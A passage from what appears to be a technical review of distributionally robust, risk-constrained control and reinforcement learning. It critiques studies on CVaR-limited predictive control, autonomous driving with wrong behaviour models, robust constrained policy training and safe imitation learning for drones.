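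A violation rate below α is also a weaker condition than the CVaR limit. For a normally distributed safety cost, a CVaR of exactly zero at α = 20% corresponds to a violation rate of about 8%, so a controller with a rate of 15% would pass the test but exceed its CVaR limit. At α = 50% and above, even the two controllers without a CVaR constraint would pass. Averaging over 50 recordings can hide the ones that produced an unsafe controller. Measuring reliability would require counting the recordings for which the true CVaR stayed within the limit.

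The guard raised the controller's average cost only slightly when the limits were easier to meet. In a second test, the controller followed a sine wave between limits of −2 and 2, with ε = 0.0001 and α = 20%. Its average cost was 0.3065 with the guard and 0.3062 with the same predictor but no guard.

### Driving with a wrong model of the other car

In *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan (2024) simulated a left turn at a junction in CARLA, a driving simulator. The controller predicted that an oncoming car would keep its speed and steering, but the car turned. The order-2 ball surrounded a normal distribution predicted by this wrong model, so the test measures protection against changed behaviour.

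They ran three controllers 20 times each, with α = 15%:

| Controller | Collisions avoided | Computation time relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 0% | 1.0 |
| Fixed radius of 5 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Radius adjusted to recent prediction errors | 100% | 1.4 |

With the fixed radius, the controller sometimes had no feasible action or could not solve its optimization problem in time. The average driving cost was 3,714 with the fixed radius and 295 with the adjusted one. A radius that is too large can make a controller less safe as well as less efficient, because the vehicle must still act when no plan meets the constraint.

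The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the radius, because the third controller also used a better method to estimate the other car's position and speed. Even with no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The controller without a ball may also have been an unfair baseline. Sung and colleagues define the safety cost as minus the squared distance between the cars and require it to be at most zero. That condition always holds, so by this formula the controller without a ball had no effective safety constraint. The ball adds ε/√α, which is 12.9 at the fixed radius, so the cars' centres must stay at least 3.6 metres apart. An ordinary controller with a fixed minimum distance would have been a better comparison.

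### Training a policy under robust constraints

In reinforcement learning, the constraint has to hold while the policy is changing. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a training loop for this problem, but it constrains a worst-case expected value instead of CVaR. The agent earns an ordinary reward and a separate safety reward, for example for each step spent away from the edge of a road. V_r(π) and V_g(π) are the worst-case expected totals of these two rewards under policy π. The goal is to maximise V_r(π) while keeping V_g(π) at or above a threshold τ.

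The loop combines both aims in one function, where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of falling short of the safety threshold:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ · (V_g(π) − τ)

Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign before λ, but that would reward violations. Each round has four steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and find the policy with the highest L. This requires estimating the worst-case reward and the worst-case safety total.
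2. Add the policy to those from earlier rounds. The result is a mixed policy, which picks one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.
3. Compare the highest L that any policy can reach at the average λ so far with the lowest L that any λ gives the mixed policy. Stop if the gap is small enough.
4. Otherwise, update λ. It rises if the policies fall short of the threshold and falls if they have safety to spare.

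The loop can find the solution because the problem has strong duality, meaning that choosing the policy first and then the worst λ gives the same value as choosing λ first and then the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove this for mixed policies, provided that some policy exceeds every safety threshold. The proof uses the fact that L is linear in the mixture weights, since the value of a mixed policy is the weighted average of the values of its parts.

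A mixed policy meets its constraint only on average. If the threshold is 8, an equal mix of policies with safety totals of 10 and 6 meets the constraint, even though half the episodes follow a policy that violates it.

CVaR needs more care, because a mix of policies can have a higher CVaR than the average of the policies' CVaRs. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 0 and another always has a cost of 10. Their CVaRs average 5, but an equal mix has a cost of 10 in half of all episodes, so its CVaR at α = 10% is 10. Fixing the threshold t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids this, because the constraint then limits the expected excess cost above t, which for a mix is the weighted average of the policies' expected excess costs. The duality argument should therefore apply at each fixed threshold.

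### Why ordinary updates fail

Step 1 is the hard one. Standard methods use dynamic programming, choosing the best action in each state given the current values of the next states. These greedy updates work for constrained learning without an adversary, because the ordinary reward and λ times the safety reward add up to a single reward. They also work for robust learning without constraints. They generally fail when the problem has both constraints and an adversary, because the transition probabilities that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for safety.

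For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and an adversary can shift 10 percentage points of probability between them. In the first state, the future reward is worth 10 and the weighted future safety reward is worth 0. In the second, the values are reversed. The worst-case expected reward is 4, when the adversary shifts probability to the second state. The worst-case expected safety reward is also 4, when the adversary shifts probability to the first. The robust total is therefore 8. If both rewards were instead worth 5 in each state, shifting probability would change nothing and the total would be 10. The combined value of each state is 10 in both examples, so an update that uses only combined values cannot give the correct robust total for both.

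Zhang and colleagues prove that, for general ambiguity sets, no update rule can both allow greedy choices and converge to the correct combined value for every policy and every λ. The result doesn't rule out methods that change the whole policy at once, such as gradient methods, but Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work on such methods lacks a guarantee for the complete procedure.

They do solve one special case, in which the adversary may replace a share θ of each transition distribution with anything, and there is a fail state, such as leaving the track, where both rewards stay at zero. Entering the fail state with probability θ is then the worst case for both reward and safety. The worst-case value of the next state is 1 − θ times its usual average, so the only change is that the discount factor β is multiplied by 1 − θ, and greedy updates work again.

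### The car-racing test

Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated racing car with penalties for driving slowly and for driving near the edge of the track. They trained an ordinary constrained policy with β = 0.95 and two robust ones with β = 0.925 (θ of about 2.6%) and β = 0.90 (θ of about 5.3%), using 25 rounds per training run. They then changed the car's power, inertia, braking and steering, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

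The robust policies satisfied the constraints under more of the changes to the car than the ordinary policy did. They also earned more reward under some steering changes. The test did not vary the amount of training data, so the results are evidence only of protection against changes to the car.

A lower discount factor might also help when data are scarce. It shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − β), from 20 steps to 10 in the most robust case. In Deng and colleagues' bounds for expected rewards, the data needed for a fixed accuracy grow as the cube of the horizon, so halving the horizon cuts the data needed by a factor of eight. But the policy also gives less weight to later rewards, and only a test with different sample sizes could show whether needing less data outweighs that drawback.

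### Learning from an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded decisions. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026), a simulated drone learns from ten expert flights with 150 data points each. The expert flies in a circle of radius 0.8, and the safe region ends at 0.8 in two directions, so the circle touches both edges.

At each recorded state, the training program predicts the drone's next state and puts an order-2 ball around that single prediction. If the worst-case CVaR of the distance past an edge is positive, the program adds a penalty to the imitation error. For straight edges, the worst-case CVaR is at most the predicted distance past the edge plus ε/√(α/2), where the 2 is the number of edges.

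Aboudonia and Hovakimyan then flew the drone with disturbances that were absent from the expert's flights. The ordinary policy strayed into the unsafe region even with an adaptive controller that corrects for disturbances. The robust policy, with the same adaptive controller, followed the circle where there was room and turned inward near the edges. They show the flight paths but give no violation rate.

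With a single prediction at the centre, the CVaR penalty is only a fixed buffer. Moving both edges inward by ε/√(α/2) and penalising any predicted crossing would give the same penalty without using CVaR or a ball. The test therefore shows that a buffer helps against new disturbances. It does not measure the effect of the number of expert flights, which the experiment held at ten and which does not appear in the buffer's formula.

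### Practical obstacles

In the path-planning and predictive-control tests, the controller's actions do not affect the distribution of the disturbances, so old samples remain valid for a new plan. But when a drone imitates an expert, small errors can take it to states that the expert never visited. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan train the policy to match both the expert's actions and how they change with the state, so that the drone stays closer to the recorded path. They also suggest enlarging the ball to cover the remaining gap. However, the radius needed depends on the finished policy, and training requires a radius from the start. They leave designing the policy and radius together to future work.

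A ball around the distribution of camera images would need an enormous number of samples. Sung and colleagues avoid this by putting the ball around the distribution of the safety cost, which is a single number. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) instead describes uncertainty about an obstacle's position. A neural network estimates the position from sensor data, along with the uncertainty in its mean and variance. The ambiguity set contains the normal distributions that are plausible given these estimates, so it grows as the estimated uncertainty rises. This removes the need to compare images, but the set is too small when the network's estimate is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. The restriction to normal distributions also excludes heavy tails.

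If the search for the worst case stops too early, it understates the risk, and an unsafe policy can satisfy the constraint. For the imitation part of their objective, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan suggest gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a state in the direction that increases the error. For safety, they use the explicit bound instead. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues replace the sharp minima and maxima in their score with smooth versions that never overstate it, so this approximation is conservative. Their planner must still search for the worst disturbance, and a local search can miss it.

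Small errors can also build up over many steps. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in step 1 of their loop. If each round of updates has an error of at most e₁ in evaluating the policy and e₂ in improving it, the loss after many updates is at most (2βe₁ + e₂)/(1 − β)². With β = 0.95 and both errors equal to 0.01, the bound is 11.6, while a reward of at most 1 per step totals at most 20. The actual loss may be far smaller, but such a loose guarantee would be of little use to a designer who relies on a neural network for both evaluation and improvement.

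The predictive-control study fixed the radius ε at 0.0001 for its later experiments after trying six values on the same simulated system. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose their radius empirically. Tuning is reasonable in practice, but a radius chosen this way is likely to give a lower violation rate on the task used for tuning than on a new one.

Sung and colleagues propose setting the radius from recent prediction errors:

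ε = ε_max · tanh(F)

Here F is the root mean square of the last 30 estimated errors in the other car's acceleration and steering, relative to their expected noise. As F grows, tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The designer still has to choose ε_max. The rule may also adjust the radius less than it appears to. Even if the predictions are perfect and the noise has its assumed size, F is about √2 because there are two inputs, so the radius is 89% of its maximum.

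A fairer test would tune the radius on one group of simulated recordings and count violations on another. Repeating this in the same environment with recordings of 50, 200 and 1,000 steps would measure how much the ball protects against a small sample.
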